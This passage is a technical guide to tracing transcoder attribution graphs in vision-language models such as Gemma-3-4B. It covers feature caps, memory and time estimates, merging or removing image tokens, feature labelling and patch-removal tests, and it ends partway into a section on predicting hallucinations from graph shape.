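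Error nodes may also take up much of the graph. The library's setting limits "feature nodes", which suggests that it doesn't cap error nodes. If so, an image prompt of 276 positions adds 9,384 error nodes, more than the number of feature nodes. A researcher can check this from the size of the returned matrix. At the cap, with ten logits, it should have 17,170 nodes if error nodes are uncapped and 7,786 if the graph has none. The larger matrix takes about 0.6 GB at two bytes per weight, so pruning it is easy compared with computing it.

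The share of active features that the cap covers also depends on the transcoders. At k = 32, the same 7,500 features would be 2.5% of those active in the image prompt. With a cross-layer transcoder that has 100 active features per position in total, they would be 27%, slightly more than the share for the short text with k = 48.

The review by Lindsey and colleagues gives another reason to consider a smaller k. They trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small at different levels of sparsity and pruned the resulting graphs to different sizes. Pruning too much or not at all gave worse graphs than starting with sparser transcoders. They estimate that the best starting point has 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph. The image traces start with 1,632 active features per position and end with about 7, a reduction of more than 200-fold. But this estimate comes from text prompts,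 where most tokens may matter. In an image, much of the reduction may come from removing whole regions irrelevant to the question.

### Running time for text and images

Text graphs with the same cap take much less time to compute. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times ranging from seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 to "a minute or two" for the 14-billion-parameter version. The image trace took 20 minutes on a model with only about four billion parameters, which is 10 to 20 times as long as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 took.

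The cap makes this comparison more useful than most because it allows the same maximum number of backward passes in both cases. The image may not explain the whole difference, because the models, transcoders and software also differed, and the vision-language model needed a modified library.

Other figures for text prompts are broadly consistent. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, describes graphs that appear a few seconds after a user submits a prompt. When the site added a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, it limited that model's prompts to 64 tokens, a quarter of the number Gemma 3 uses for one image, until it could reduce memory use. *CodeCircuit*, the study of model-written code, used a slightly higher feature cap, exploring up to 8,192 features in batches of 64, also on short text prompts.

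A rough calculation suggests that backward passes took only a small part of the 20 minutes. A batch of 256 targets covers 256 × 276, or about 71,000, positions. At two operations per parameter and position, a model with four billion parameters needs at most about 570 trillion operations per batch. An H100 is rated at nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second in bfloat16. At a third of that speed, a batch would take under two seconds and all 30 batches about a minute. The actual time should be even shorter, because the passes skip the MLPs.

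The estimate of 20 hours for an uncapped graph assumes that the run reached its cap and spent all 20 minutes on passes. If passes took only one minute, they would take about an hour in the full graph. The other 19 minutes could have gone to reading transcoders from disk, smaller batches or inefficient code, and the total for the full graph would also depend on how that time grows. Timing each stage of one capped run would narrow this range, but memory would still be the harder limit.

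### Signs that the cap is too low

The most direct sign that the cap is too low is that the graph changes when the cap rises. A researcher can build the graph with a cap of 7,500 features and again with 15,000, then compare the most influential features and the main paths. If a new path from the image appears, the lower cap had left it out. If the main paths stay the same and the added features all have low scores, the lower cap was probably enough, although several added copies of one feature can be important together.

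Influence that collects at unexplored features is another sign of a low cap, visible in a single run. More exploration reduces this share, as the table for the five-node graph shows, but it can't remove the error at ordinary error nodes, which comes from the transcoder. In that example the share at R rose from 0.20 to 0.32 because exploring G revealed another edge from R. If software reports unexplored features and error nodes as one total, the researcher needs a second run to tell a low cap from a poor transcoder.

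Summary scores fall for the same reason. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at embeddings instead of error nodes. The completeness score is the share of incoming edge weight that comes from features or embeddings, with each target weighted by its influence. Because each edge is counted separately, a path that runs from an error node through features gets partial credit. In the five-node graph, lowering the cap from two features to one cuts the replacement score from 0.68 to 0.02 and the completeness score from 0.86 to 0.39.

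For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.723 for one set of GPT-2 transcoders. They also write that error nodes are often too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits. A low score on an image prompt therefore doesn't prove that the cap caused it.

These scores can be misleading if the software deletes the unexplored features before it normalises the weights. In the five-node graph with a cap of one, deleting F would leave G with inputs from E and R only. The replacement score would rise from 0.024 to 0.125, although the software had traced nothing more. Adding up the signed edges into a feature exposes the loss, because the sum should equal the feature's pre-activation, apart from bias terms. For G the full sum is 19 − 1 + 5 = 23, but without F it is 4.

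Pruning can inflate the score in a similar way. Removing R from the example leaves the embedding as the only source, so the pruned graph would score a perfect 1. To prevent this, Lindsey and colleagues add the output of every removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position before they calculate the score. They also keep the original error nodes in the calculation. The score then reflects what pruning removed.

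With an image prompt, the researcher can also replace the picture with a blank one and see whether the answer changes. If it does, but the graph traces almost no influence to the image tokens, the graph is missing something. The cap may be the cause, particularly if most of the explored features are at text positions or in the upper layers. Frozen attention could also be responsible, and raising the cap can't correct for that.

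### Choosing the cap and thresholds

No published standard exists for the cap on an image prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues chose even their thresholds for text by eye. The procedure below sets the cap first because changing it requires new backward passes.

1. **Choose a narrow target.** The default covers up to ten candidate tokens, and the expansion spends part of its budget on each. The library of Hanna and colleagues can instead trace the difference between two logits. For the six-fingered hand, the difference between "five" and "six" would direct the budget to whatever separates the two answers.
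2. **Estimate the cost of a row.** In the 276-position prompt, each explored feature adds a row of about 460,000 weights, or 0.92 MB at two bytes each. If the software stores rows in this form, caps of 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 take about 7, 14 and 28 GB, plus the model, the transcoders and working memory.
3. **Run at 7,500 and save the unpruned graph.** The researcher should record the time for each stage and the shares of influence at embeddings, error nodes and unexplored features. If the library doesn't report the last of these, the sums of incoming edges give an indication.
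4. **Double the cap until the result is stable.** If time grows in proportion to the cap, runs at 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 would take 20, 40 and 80 minutes on an H100, or two hours and 20 minutes in all. A reasonable rule is to stop when doubling changes fewer than 5 of the 100 most influential features and the unexplored share is below 10%. These limits are only suggestions, and a claim that the image had no effect calls for stricter ones.
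5. **Set the node threshold.** Starting from 0.8, the researcher can prune the saved graph again at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The most useful setting is the highest that still gives a readable graph. If the main path appears only at 0.9, its nodes have low individual scores, and their copies at other positions deserve a closer look.
6. **Set the edge threshold.** The default of 0.98 is a sensible start. Lowering it thins out a crowded diagram without removing nodes, but it can cut the weak edges through which many image positions feed one text feature.

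Repeating every step for each prompt in a related set would take a lot of computation. Even for text, Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts because graphs are computationally demanding to generate. A researcher could find a stable cap on a few of the hardest images, such as crowded scenes or pages of small print, and use it for the rest. All the graphs in a comparison should then have the same cap, thresholds and target, and the researcher should record how much influence remained unexplored in each.

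Some prompts' graphs will still change at the highest cap that fits in memory. By the same estimate of row size, four images with the text have about 1.74 million possible sources, so each explored feature takes 3.5 MB and a cap of 30,000 takes 104 GB. At that size, reducing the number of image positions helps more than raising the cap, because every row is shorter and the same number of passes covers a larger share of the features.

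## Merging or removing image positions

A researcher can reduce the number of image positions after the trace or before it. Merging nodes after the trace makes the graph easier to read and prune, but by then the backward passes have already run. Removing image tokens before the trace saves time and memory too. However, the model then processes a different input, so the graph describes that run instead of the original one.

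### Merging each feature over all positions

The most detailed measurements of merging come from Mazur and colleagues, who traced single features in the image generator FLUX.1. At the resolution they used, FLUX.1 has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. They limited each graph to 1,000 backward passes. Tracing a graph and then testing it took a median of 40 minutes on one H100.

After the last pass, their software replaces all the nodes for one feature with a single node and adds up their edges:

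merged edge from s to t = sum of A(s at p → t) over all positions p

It also merges error nodes, leaving one of each kind for each layer and modality, and reduces the input embeddings to one node for the image and one for the text. Each merged node still belongs to a single layer, so the graph has no loops and the influence formula still works.

The table gives the median sizes for 51 graphs that explain a feature at an image position and 35 that explain a feature at a text position.

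| Stage | Nodes, image feature | Edges, image feature | Nodes, text feature | Edges, text feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

Merging reduced the number of nodes about 12-fold in the graphs for image features and 4-fold in those for text features. Pruning then reduced nodes by another factor of about 2.4 and edges by a factor of about 10, averaged over both groups. The pruned graphs for image features ended up smaller than those for text features, although they had started more than twice as large. Mazur and colleagues explain that a few features carry most of the influence in the image graphs, so pruning that retains 80% of the influence leaves fewer features.

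Most of the 12-fold drop came from merging error and input nodes, which is also Mazur and colleagues' explanation. A graph with 1,000 backward passes has at most 1,000 feature nodes, so more than 9,000 of the 10,356 nodes must have been errors and input embeddings. Merging leaves at most 62 of those (two kinds of error for each of two modalities in 15 lower layers, plus two inputs). At least 838 of the 900 nodes in the merged graph were therefore features, which had an average of at most 1.2 copies each before merging.

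A capped graph of Gemma-3-4B would shrink for the same reason. With one image, 20 text tokens and a cap of 7,500 features, it has up to 17,170 nodes, of which 9,384 are errors and 276 are embeddings. Merging those by layer and modality leaves 70, so the graph falls to 7,580 nodes even if no feature repeats. If every explored feature had ten copies, about 830 nodes would remain. (Both results are arithmetic.)

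Merging should come before pruning, which might otherwise discard some of a feature's weak copies and so understate its effect.

Neither step reduces the 40 minutes, which depend on the number of passes. To test whether more passes were worthwhile, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 30 features with budgets of 500 and 1,500. They compared each graph's predicted effects with the effects of removing features from the original model. The rank correlation rose only from 0.658 to 0.691, while the pruned graph grew from 317 to 652 nodes.

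### When contributions cancel

A merged edge shows only a feature's net effect, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a picture has a red ball on each side, and someone asks whether the red ball is on the left or the right. A researcher traces a feature T that promotes the answer "left". A feature for the word "left" in the question has an edge to T, and a feature for red is active at one image position on each side of the picture. If the red feature's contributions to T from those two positions have opposite signs, merging the positions can hide both.

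| Source | Edge to T before merging | Edge to T after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Red, left position | +3 | |
| Red, right position | −3 | |
| Red, merged | | 0 |
| "Left" in the question | +1 | +1 |

T's pre-activation is 1 in both graphs. Before merging, the absolute weights add up to 7, and the two red nodes account for 6 of that. After merging, the word in the question accounts for the whole total, so pruning would remove the red feature. But without the red ball on the left, T's pre-activation would fall to −2 and T would switch off.

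Comparing the sum of a feature's incoming edges with its pre-activation can't show whether contributions cancelled during merging, because merging preserves that sum exactly. In the graphs for image features, the median gap between the sum and the pre-activation was 6.5% before merging, because the software had dropped very weak edges, and pruning raised it to 10.9%. In the graphs for text features, pruning raised the gap from 4.2% to 8.3%.

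Merging image positions can also cancel out transcoder errors. If the error contributes +5 to a node from one position and −5 from another, the merged error node's edge to that node has a weight of zero, as if the transcoder had made no error. Researchers should therefore calculate replacement and completeness scores before merging.

Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that merging can hide cancellation, though they judge from inspection that this was not the main limitation of their own graphs. They store a map of each feature's activations alongside its merged node. The map shows where the feature is active, but because activations are never negative, it can't show where the feature's contribution to the target was negative. To see that, a researcher also has to save the contribution from each position.

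A simple fix is to merge the positive and negative contributions separately. The red feature would then have two edges to T, +3 and −3. They still add up to zero, but both stay in the ranking. This at most doubles the number of merged edges.

Cancellation measurably changes which connections rank highest in text models. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) studied circuits made of attention heads and MLPs instead of transcoder features. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They ranked the connections twice, once by summing absolute scores over positions and once by letting scores of opposite sign cancel within each sentence. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between different samples of sentences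 ranked in the same way. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

They also found the opposite problem: merging favours connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one. Ranking by total absolute score instead of the largest score at any position changed 17.5% of the top 1% of connections. Image prompts have many more positions than these sentences, so a weak background feature can more easily accumulate a high total. For example, a grass feature that contributes 0.05 at each of 150 positions has a merged edge of 7.5 and ranks above a whisker feature that contributes 5 at one position. That ranking is correct for the total effect of the grass but misleading about which part of the picture mattered.

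### Merging during the trace

Merging positions before the backward passes could also reduce the number of passes needed. The traced model is linear, so one pass from the sum of several pre-activations gives the sum of their incoming edges. An otter feature active at 60 positions could then need one pass instead of 60.

Mazur and colleagues expand each position separately because merging first would change which features the software explores. If a source's contributions cancelled after merging, that source would never enter the graph. Ranking groups by their summed absolute influence would prevent cancellation at that stage, but edges could still cancel inside the shared pass, and copies with very different effects on the answer would receive equal weight. A sensible first test would be to compare this approach with a trace of separate positions on a small prompt.

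A safer way to save storage is to run separate passes but merge the sources before storing each result. Each pass for the 276-position prompt produces about 460,000 weights, which the software could immediately sum by feature and region. This takes as long as before, but each stored row is shorter. The researcher has to choose the regions beforehand because the individual weights are not kept.

### Grouping positions by region

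Merging by region is a compromise between keeping every position and keeping none. Haklay and colleagues do something similar for text by dividing prompts into spans, each a run of neighbouring tokens with the same role. For example, the subject span is "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague", which has more tokens, in another. They score an edge between two spans by summing the scores of all the token-level edges between them and averaging over the prompts. Contributions can still cancel within a span but not between spans.

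Before any selection, their graphs for the Mary-and-John sentences averaged about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Sentences from a gender-bias test gave 33 to 34 million edges in Llama-3-8B. These graphs connect heads and MLPs at each position, so their sizes aren't comparable with those of feature graphs.

Circuits based on spans reproduced the models' behaviour with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position. A circuit that ignores position must include each of its connections at every position, so merging all positions can make the explanation larger.

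The choice of spans also matters. In one task, GPT-2 Small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. A language model given only the text put all four digits of the first year into one span. People separated the first two digits from the last two, and so did a language model that was also given the tokens that most affected GPT-2's output. At small sizes, the circuits with the undivided year matched GPT-2's behaviour less well.

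For an image, the simplest regions are the cells of a grid. Gemma 3's 16 by 16 grid of image tokens divides into 16 cells of 4 by 4 tokens, which with 20 text tokens leaves 36 groups instead of 276 positions. How much this saves depends on how many features the tokens in a cell share:

- If all 16 tokens in a cell have the same 48 active features in every layer, the full graph falls from 460,092 nodes to about 60,000 and its matrix from 423 GB to 7.2 GB.
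- If they have no features in common, only the error and embedding nodes merge, and the graph still has about 452,000 nodes.

Real images should fall between the two, with plain sky nearer the first case and a crowded street nearer the second. The matrix shrinks during the trace only if the software merges as it goes.

Merging positions by grid cell requires no judgement about the picture, but it can split an object or combine it with its background. Regions drawn around objects, by a person or a segmentation program, are easier to interpret. The background should be its own region because features for an object may be active outside it, as Kravets and colleagues found with a CLIP encoder.

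Damianos and colleagues merge features instead of image positions. For each position, they add up the contributions of all features in all layers. The resulting scores, one per position, form a map of where in the image the evidence for a word came from. The map doesn't show what the features at each position represent, and features with opposite effects at the same position can cancel out.

### Removing image tokens before the trace

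If the graph is too large to compute, the researcher has to give the language model fewer image tokens. The next table shows the calculated effect for Gemma-3-4B with 20 text tokens and 48 active features per position and layer.

| Image tokens | Positions | Nodes | Full matrix, two-byte weights | Share of features a cap of 7,500 covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 276 | 460,092 | 423 GB | 1.7% |
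| 128 | 148 | 246,716 | 122 GB | 3.1% |
| 64 | 84 | 140,028 | 39 GB | 5.5% |
| 32 | 52 | 86,684 | 15 GB | 8.8% |

Cutting the image tokens to a quarter reduces the matrix's memory use to about a tenth and triples the share of features that fit under the same cap.

Lowering the resolution is the easiest way to reduce the number of image positions in models whose token count depends on it. Halving both sides of a 1024 by 1024 photograph cuts Qwen3-VL's count from 1,024 to 256. In Gemma 4, lowering the token budget from 280 to 70 cuts a square photograph from 256 tokens to 64. Lowering the resolution doesn't reduce the count in Gemma 3, although turning off pan and scan removes any extra crops. For a tiled model, the researcher can keep the overview and drop some or all of the tiles. For video, the count is proportional to the number of frames. At 66 tokens per frame in Gemma 4, 32 frames fill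 2,112 positions and eight frames fill 528.

*Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) tested ways to reduce image tokens on general question sets and found that shrinking the image to a lower resolution consistently beat specialised token compression. Shrinking could remove 93.75% of the tokens while keeping at least 70% of the original performance, whereas the other methods could remove only 88.89%. With 99% of the tokens removed, shrinking still scored 51.6% on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, while two specialised methods fell to about 24%.

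The paper attributes this to many questions in these tests needing only a rough view of the whole picture. Small print needs more detail, as shown by Gemma 4's much lower InfographicVQA score with a smaller token budget. A researcher tracing an answer about a caption or a chart label should crop to the relevant area before lowering the resolution. But cropping removes context, so it needs the same checks as any other reduction.

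### Visual token pruning

Visual token pruning keeps the image resolution and removes image tokens that a selection rule scores as unimportant. Pruning an attribution graph, by contrast, removes nodes after the model has run. Developers designed token pruning to make models faster, and they usually report how much accuracy the models keep.

The LLaVA models keep most of their performance after heavy pruning of image tokens. *BtsPruner* (2026) kept 91.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance with 32 of its 576 image tokens. *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) kept 99.7% of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's performance with about 640 of its 2,880 image tokens (22.2%).

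Accuracy fell faster in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *EntropyPrune* (2026) reports that it averaged 71.2 with all its image tokens, 66.9 with a quarter of them and 62.4 with an eighth. With an eighth of the tokens, the model lost 6.5 points on MMBench but 11.4 on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

Gemma 3 may tolerate less pruning because it starts with only 256 image tokens. *VPRune* (2026) argues that models with compact image representations are more sensitive to pruning, since the same pruning ratio leaves them with fewer tokens. Keeping a quarter of the tokens leaves 720 in LLaVA-NeXT but 64 in Gemma 3.

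Better selection could reduce these losses. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B to search for the best subset of tokens for each of 900 images, regardless of how much computation it took. These subsets clearly outperformed those from existing selection methods and came much closer to the performance with all tokens. The search is too slow for everyday use, but it could be worthwhile for someone who plans to trace one image with many questions, because each subset has to work for a broad range of questions about its image.

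Removing image tokens before the first layer reduces the number of positions in every layer of the graph. Some methods remove them only after a few layers, which leaves the early part of the graph at full size. By arithmetic, cutting Gemma 3's image from 256 tokens to 64 after the second of 34 layers would leave about 159,000 nodes, compared with 140,000 if the cut came before the first layer. Removal before the first layer is also simpler, because the tracing software doesn't have to handle different numbers of positions in different layers.

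Some methods also change the tokens they keep. *VPRune* transfers information from discarded tokens to similar ones that remain, so an embedding node may represent several parts of the picture. A researcher who needs to know where in the image the evidence was should choose a method that leaves the kept vectors unchanged. The researcher should also preserve the kept tokens' original position numbers and save the list of those tokens with the graph. Otherwise the software may draw features over the wrong part of the image.

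Selection rules based on the language model's attention have another disadvantage. If the rule keeps the tokens the model attends to most, the graph will trace the answer to those tokens, so the researcher can't cite it as evidence that the rest of the picture was irrelevant.

### Why the smaller prompt is a different computation

Removing a token affects the tokens that remain, even if their input vectors stay the same. Attention weights at each position add up to 1, so removing some tokens gives the others larger shares. Suppose that in one attention head, a text token gives a weight of 0.5 to the otter, 0.3 to the background and 0.2 to other text. If the researcher removes the background and the underlying attention scores stay the same, the otter's weight rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Edges that pass from the otter through this head grow by 43%.

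The change then spreads through the layers. A text feature just below its threshold may switch on and alter attention in later layers. In Gemma 3, the remaining image tokens also change, because they attended to the removed tokens both before and after them. Lowering the resolution changes more, since the vision encoder produces new vectors for the whole image.

In *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) sorted image tokens by their apparent role in the model. Protecting tokens with little direct connection to any meaning sometimes maintained or even improved performance after pruning. A blank patch of wall may therefore be part of the computation even when it contributes nothing a person would recognise.

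High accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same. The published figures are averages over many questions, and the model may use different evidence to reach a correct answer. For example, it might recognise an otter by its fur in the full image but by the surrounding river in the reduced one. A researcher therefore has to check whether the mechanism changed for the particular prompt being studied.

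### Checking the smaller prompt

The first checks need only ordinary runs of the model, without any backward passes.

1. **Compare the output probabilities.** The researcher runs the full and reduced prompts and records the probabilities of the leading candidates. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives a single measure of change. If "otter" falls from 0.82 to 0.74, "seal" rises from 0.10 to 0.17 and everything else together rises from 0.08 to 0.09, the change is 0.08. A different top answer means that the reduced prompt can't explain the original one.
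2. **Compare the features at the text positions.** The question has the same tokens in both runs, so its positions can be matched one to one. The researcher can run the transcoders at these positions and count how many of the strongest features appear in both runs. The last position deserves the most attention because the model produces its answer there.
3. **Compare the image features as a set.** Image positions may no longer correspond, so the researcher should ignore location and check whether the main features are still active anywhere in the image. If the otter features have disappeared but the answer is still "otter", the model has probably found another route.
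4. **Repeat with a different reduction.** If the main features persist both at a lower resolution and after token pruning, they are less likely to be a side effect of either method.
5. **Build a capped graph for each prompt.** Where memory allows, the researcher can merge both graphs over positions and compare the most influential features and main paths. The full prompt's graph may be incomplete because the cap covers so little of it, so a path found only in the reduced graph could be new or could simply have been unexplored before.

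No published threshold exists for these comparisons. A reasonable starting point is to require the same top answer, a probability change below 0.1 and at least 80 of the 100 strongest features in common at the last position. If a reduced prompt fails, the researcher should restore some of the tokens and repeat the checks. Any graph from a reduced prompt should come with a list of the removed tokens and the results of these checks.

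None of this is necessary when positions are merged after the trace, since the model has already processed the original prompt. Merging can still produce a misleading summary, but saving the separate positions makes it possible to go back to them.

### Choosing a method for the question

The right method depends on what the graph needs to show.

| Question | Merge | Keep separate | If the prompt is still too large |
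|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model recognise? | Each feature over all image positions | Positive and negative contributions | Lower the resolution |
| Where in the image was the evidence? | Each feature within a region | The regions, including the background | Crop, or remove tokens without changing the others |
| Which frame mattered? | Each feature within a frame | The frames and their timestamps | Use fewer tokens per frame, then fewer frames |

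For a question about what the model recognised, such as the animal in a photograph, location matters little and full merging gives the smallest graph. If a merged feature has large positive and negative contributions, the answer depends partly on location, and the researcher should separate that feature by region again.

A coarse grid is a sensible start for a question about where the evidence was. The researcher can then use the saved contributions to divide the most influential cells into smaller ones without tracing again. Full merging is unsuitable here because contributions from different sides of a picture are the most likely to have opposite signs.

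Merging positions across frames would make it impossible to tell which frame mattered. To keep that information, a feature active throughout a 32-frame clip should become up to 32 nodes, one per frame. Qwen3-VL merges frames in pairs, so its graph can show only which pair mattered.

Long clips may need two traces. The first can use all the frames at a low resolution to find the part that most influences the answer. The second can use only the frames from that part, with more tokens per frame. Both prompts need the checks above and should keep the original timestamps so that the model receives the correct times.

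## Labelling and testing what remains in the graph

The nodes of a pruned graph are numbered features, and the paths between them mean little until someone works out what each feature responds to. This mostly involves reading for a text graph, but an image graph requires a separate step that can take far more compute than the trace.

### Labels for text and for images

To label a text feature, a researcher collects passages in which it is active and highlights the words where it is strongest. If those words are "otter", "seal" and "walrus", "marine mammal" is a reasonable first label. Yang and colleagues note that one token and its context often explain a text feature, so a paragraph of a few hundred tokens can supply hundreds of useful examples. The 256 tokens of an image usually supply far fewer because many of them are redundant.

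Image tokens have no words to highlight, so labelling a feature that is active on them requires example images and a map of where in each image the active token got its information. For the maps, Yang and colleagues use their attention rollout of the vision encoder, which includes only the most focused attention heads in each layer.

The map depends only on the image token, so two features active at the same token of the same picture have the same map. Telling them apart requires comparing different pictures. In the graph for a photograph of a sea otter, Yang and colleagues found a feature for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. Another feature seemed to represent the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live. Anyone who had only the otter photograph would probably have labelled both features "otter".

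Even with good examples, one word may not be enough to label a feature. Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active for a single distinct token, while about half were active for 21 to 100. Features in low layers are even harder to label. Yang and colleagues believe these layers hold features for colours and simple patterns, but they have no mature method for identifying them.

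### What the labels cost

Yang and colleagues searched for examples in 28,000 images and 10,000 texts of 2,048 tokens each. Collecting the activations took about 60 times as long as tracing the graph.

| Step | H100 time | When it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing one graph | 20 minutes | For every prompt |
| Collecting activations for about 1,000 features | 20 hours | For every feature without saved examples |
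| Making attention maps for 28,000 images | About 2 hours | Once for the whole image set |

The maps take up about 2 TB, which works out to 71 MB per image. They don't depend on the graph, so they can be reused for every later trace.

Tools for text models usually compute examples for all features in advance. Yang and colleagues compute them only for features that appear in the graph, to save time and storage. Their transcoders have about 5.6 million features in total, and a pruned graph contains fewer than 2,000 of them. At 72 seconds per feature, based on the 20 hours, the full set would take about 111,000 H100-hours, or nearly 13 years on one GPU.

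That estimate is probably too high, because one run of the model can supply activations for many features at once. A rough calculation like the one for the backward passes suggests that a single run over all the images and texts should take well under an hour. The rest of the 20 hours may have gone to repeated runs for different groups of features, or to sorting and saving examples. Someone who plans to trace many prompts should time these stages before deciding to label one graph at a time.

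A small set of related pictures can help more than a larger general collection. Yang and colleagues gathered 20 to 100 images from the internet that resembled the traced image. For the sea otter they used 30 otter pictures, which made the features much clearer and added almost no computing time. However, with only otter pictures, a researcher can't tell whether a feature responds to otters or to wet fur. The set should also include similar pictures without otters, such as seals, beavers and a river with no animal in it.

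Someone still has to read the collected examples and group similar features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimated that this takes one to two hours for a fully annotated text graph. They had a language model do it instead, using five text examples per feature. This cost about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the intermediate step is Texas.

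Those prices are low partly because the examples already existed on Neuronpedia. A new set of image features would first require the 20 hours, and the labelling model would have to examine pictures and maps. Yang and colleagues judged existing automatic methods too expensive and relied on human experts. They describe the effort as substantial but don't say how many hours it took.

### How reliable the maps and examples are

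Yang and colleagues warn that their attention rollout maps sometimes fail to locate the relevant region, and rollout also did poorly in a test on image classifiers. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared it with three other kinds of map on a standard vision transformer. They scored each map by the area it shared with the object, as a fraction of the area covered by either. On VOC, a set of everyday photographs, rollout scored 0.07 and the best method 0.37. Rollout also came last on all three image sets when they removed patches in order of importance and measured the effect on the classifier. Yang and colleagues' maps may be better than these scores suggest, because Gemma 3's encoder is a different model and they select attention heads before the rollout.

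Example images can also mislead, since texture, colour and shape often occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of evidence about sparse autoencoder features from vision encoders. The researchers gave a language model the evidence for a feature and two new images, and asked which image activated the feature more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The results below are for SigLIP 2, a later encoder from the same family as Gemma 3's.

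| Evidence for the feature | Correct, bird photographs | Correct, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 59.8% | 71.1% |
| Images with high activation | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Images with high and low activation | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| The same, plus reconstructed images | 69.2% | 73.9% |

For the last row, they raised and lowered the feature in the encoder and turned the changed vectors back into pictures, which requires a separate decoder network. Adding images with low activation improved the results more, and it is easy because the search for examples already covers them. The written description did worst, so a researcher should save the example images with the graph, not just the labels. Even well-supported labels are still guesses, as the 68% accuracy on bird photographs shows.

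### Removing the highest-ranked patches

A graph may trace an answer to a few image tokens, but the model might give the same answer without them. The direct test is to remove those tokens and run the model again.

Damianos and colleagues studied captions of Flickr30K photographs, using Gemma-3-4B and their transcoders with k = 64. They chose a noun or adjective in the caption and ranked the image tokens, which they call patches, by the sum of each token's feature contributions to that word's logit. Each contribution is calculated like an edge weight, but with the gradient of the logit with respect to the output of the layer's MLP.

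They then set the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring patches to zero and measured the change in the word's probability and in the entropy of the output, which is higher when the model is less certain. They repeated the test with patches chosen using sparse autoencoders of the same width and sparsity. In their examples, zeroing the patches chosen using transcoders lowered the probability more and raised the entropy more, particularly with 5 or 10 patches. Both kinds of network reconstructed the MLP outputs about equally well, so reconstruction accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

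As a control, they ran the removal test on photographs paired with questions that need no picture. The probability of the answer and the entropy hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than the near absence of image connections in their traces, because removing any ten patches should have no effect if the model doesn't need the picture, however badly the method ranks patches.

The evidence behind their claims differs in strength:

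| Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top patches makes the word less likely | Selected captions | Examples |
| Transcoders choose better patches than sparse autoencoders | Selected captions | Examples |
| An irrelevant image has almost no influence | Selected questions | Examples |
| Graphs of correct and hallucinated answers differ in shape | 150 answers, with three of five measures significant at p < 0.01 | Statistics |
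| The shape helps to predict hallucination | The same 150 answers, AUC 0.68 | Statistics |

### From examples to averages

*Saliency-R1* (2026) ran removal tests on enough images to report averages, using 1,000 from each of three datasets with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It removed the most important 5%, 15% and 30% of pixels, then added the same pixels to a blank canvas. If the pixels are ranked well, the likelihood of the model's output falls quickly as they are removed and recovers quickly as they are added. The same percentages of Gemma 3's 256 image tokens would be about 13, 38 and 77 tokens.

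*Tracing the Evidence* ran both tests on six sets of visual reasoning questions, and one of its examples shows how a partial trace can misrank a patch. In a picture of an officer, the patch with the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 when the method counted only direct effects on the answer, 51st when it followed the strongest path, and 2nd when it added up all paths. These paths ran through words the model had generated, not through transcoder features, but a node cap could hide a patch in the same way.

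A removal test needs a comparison with other patches from the same image. The top ten patches may sit together on one object, so a connected block of the same size from elsewhere in the image is a fairer control than ten random patches, which will usually be scattered. Removing a whole face probably does more damage than removing ten separate bits of wall, fur and sky. If removing the top patches lowers the word's probability by 0.30 on average and removing the control blocks lowers it by 0.25, the ranking has added little.

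The effect of removing a patch also depends on what replaces it. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced layer outputs at image positions with their mean, zeros, random noise or the values of another image token. The mean preserved the model's behaviour most consistently in the early layers that could tolerate replacement. Part of the drop after zeroing may therefore come from the unusual input rather than the missing evidence. Repeating the test with mean values would help separate these effects.

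Removing pixels is a different test from removing image tokens. Blanking pixels can change the vectors that the encoder produces for the whole image. If the researcher blanks a token after encoding, its neighbours may still carry information about the same object, so a small effect doesn't prove that the object was irrelevant.

Neither version tests the features between the image and the answer. To test them, Yang and colleagues change a feature's activation and add the difference, multiplied by the feature's decoder vector, to the residual stream. With a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and activated features from a graph for Earth. The later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth. They ran these tests on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and judged the results by inspection, so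 these results are examples too. With images, the researcher also has to change every important copy of a feature, since suppressing one copy out of 60 may have no visible effect.

### Predicting hallucinations from the graph's shape

Damianos and colleagues also tested whether a graph's shape can reveal a hallucinated answer. They used 150 of Gemma-3-4B's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. GPT-5 labelled 50 of the answers as correct and 100 as hallucinated. For each answer, the researchers calculated five averages.

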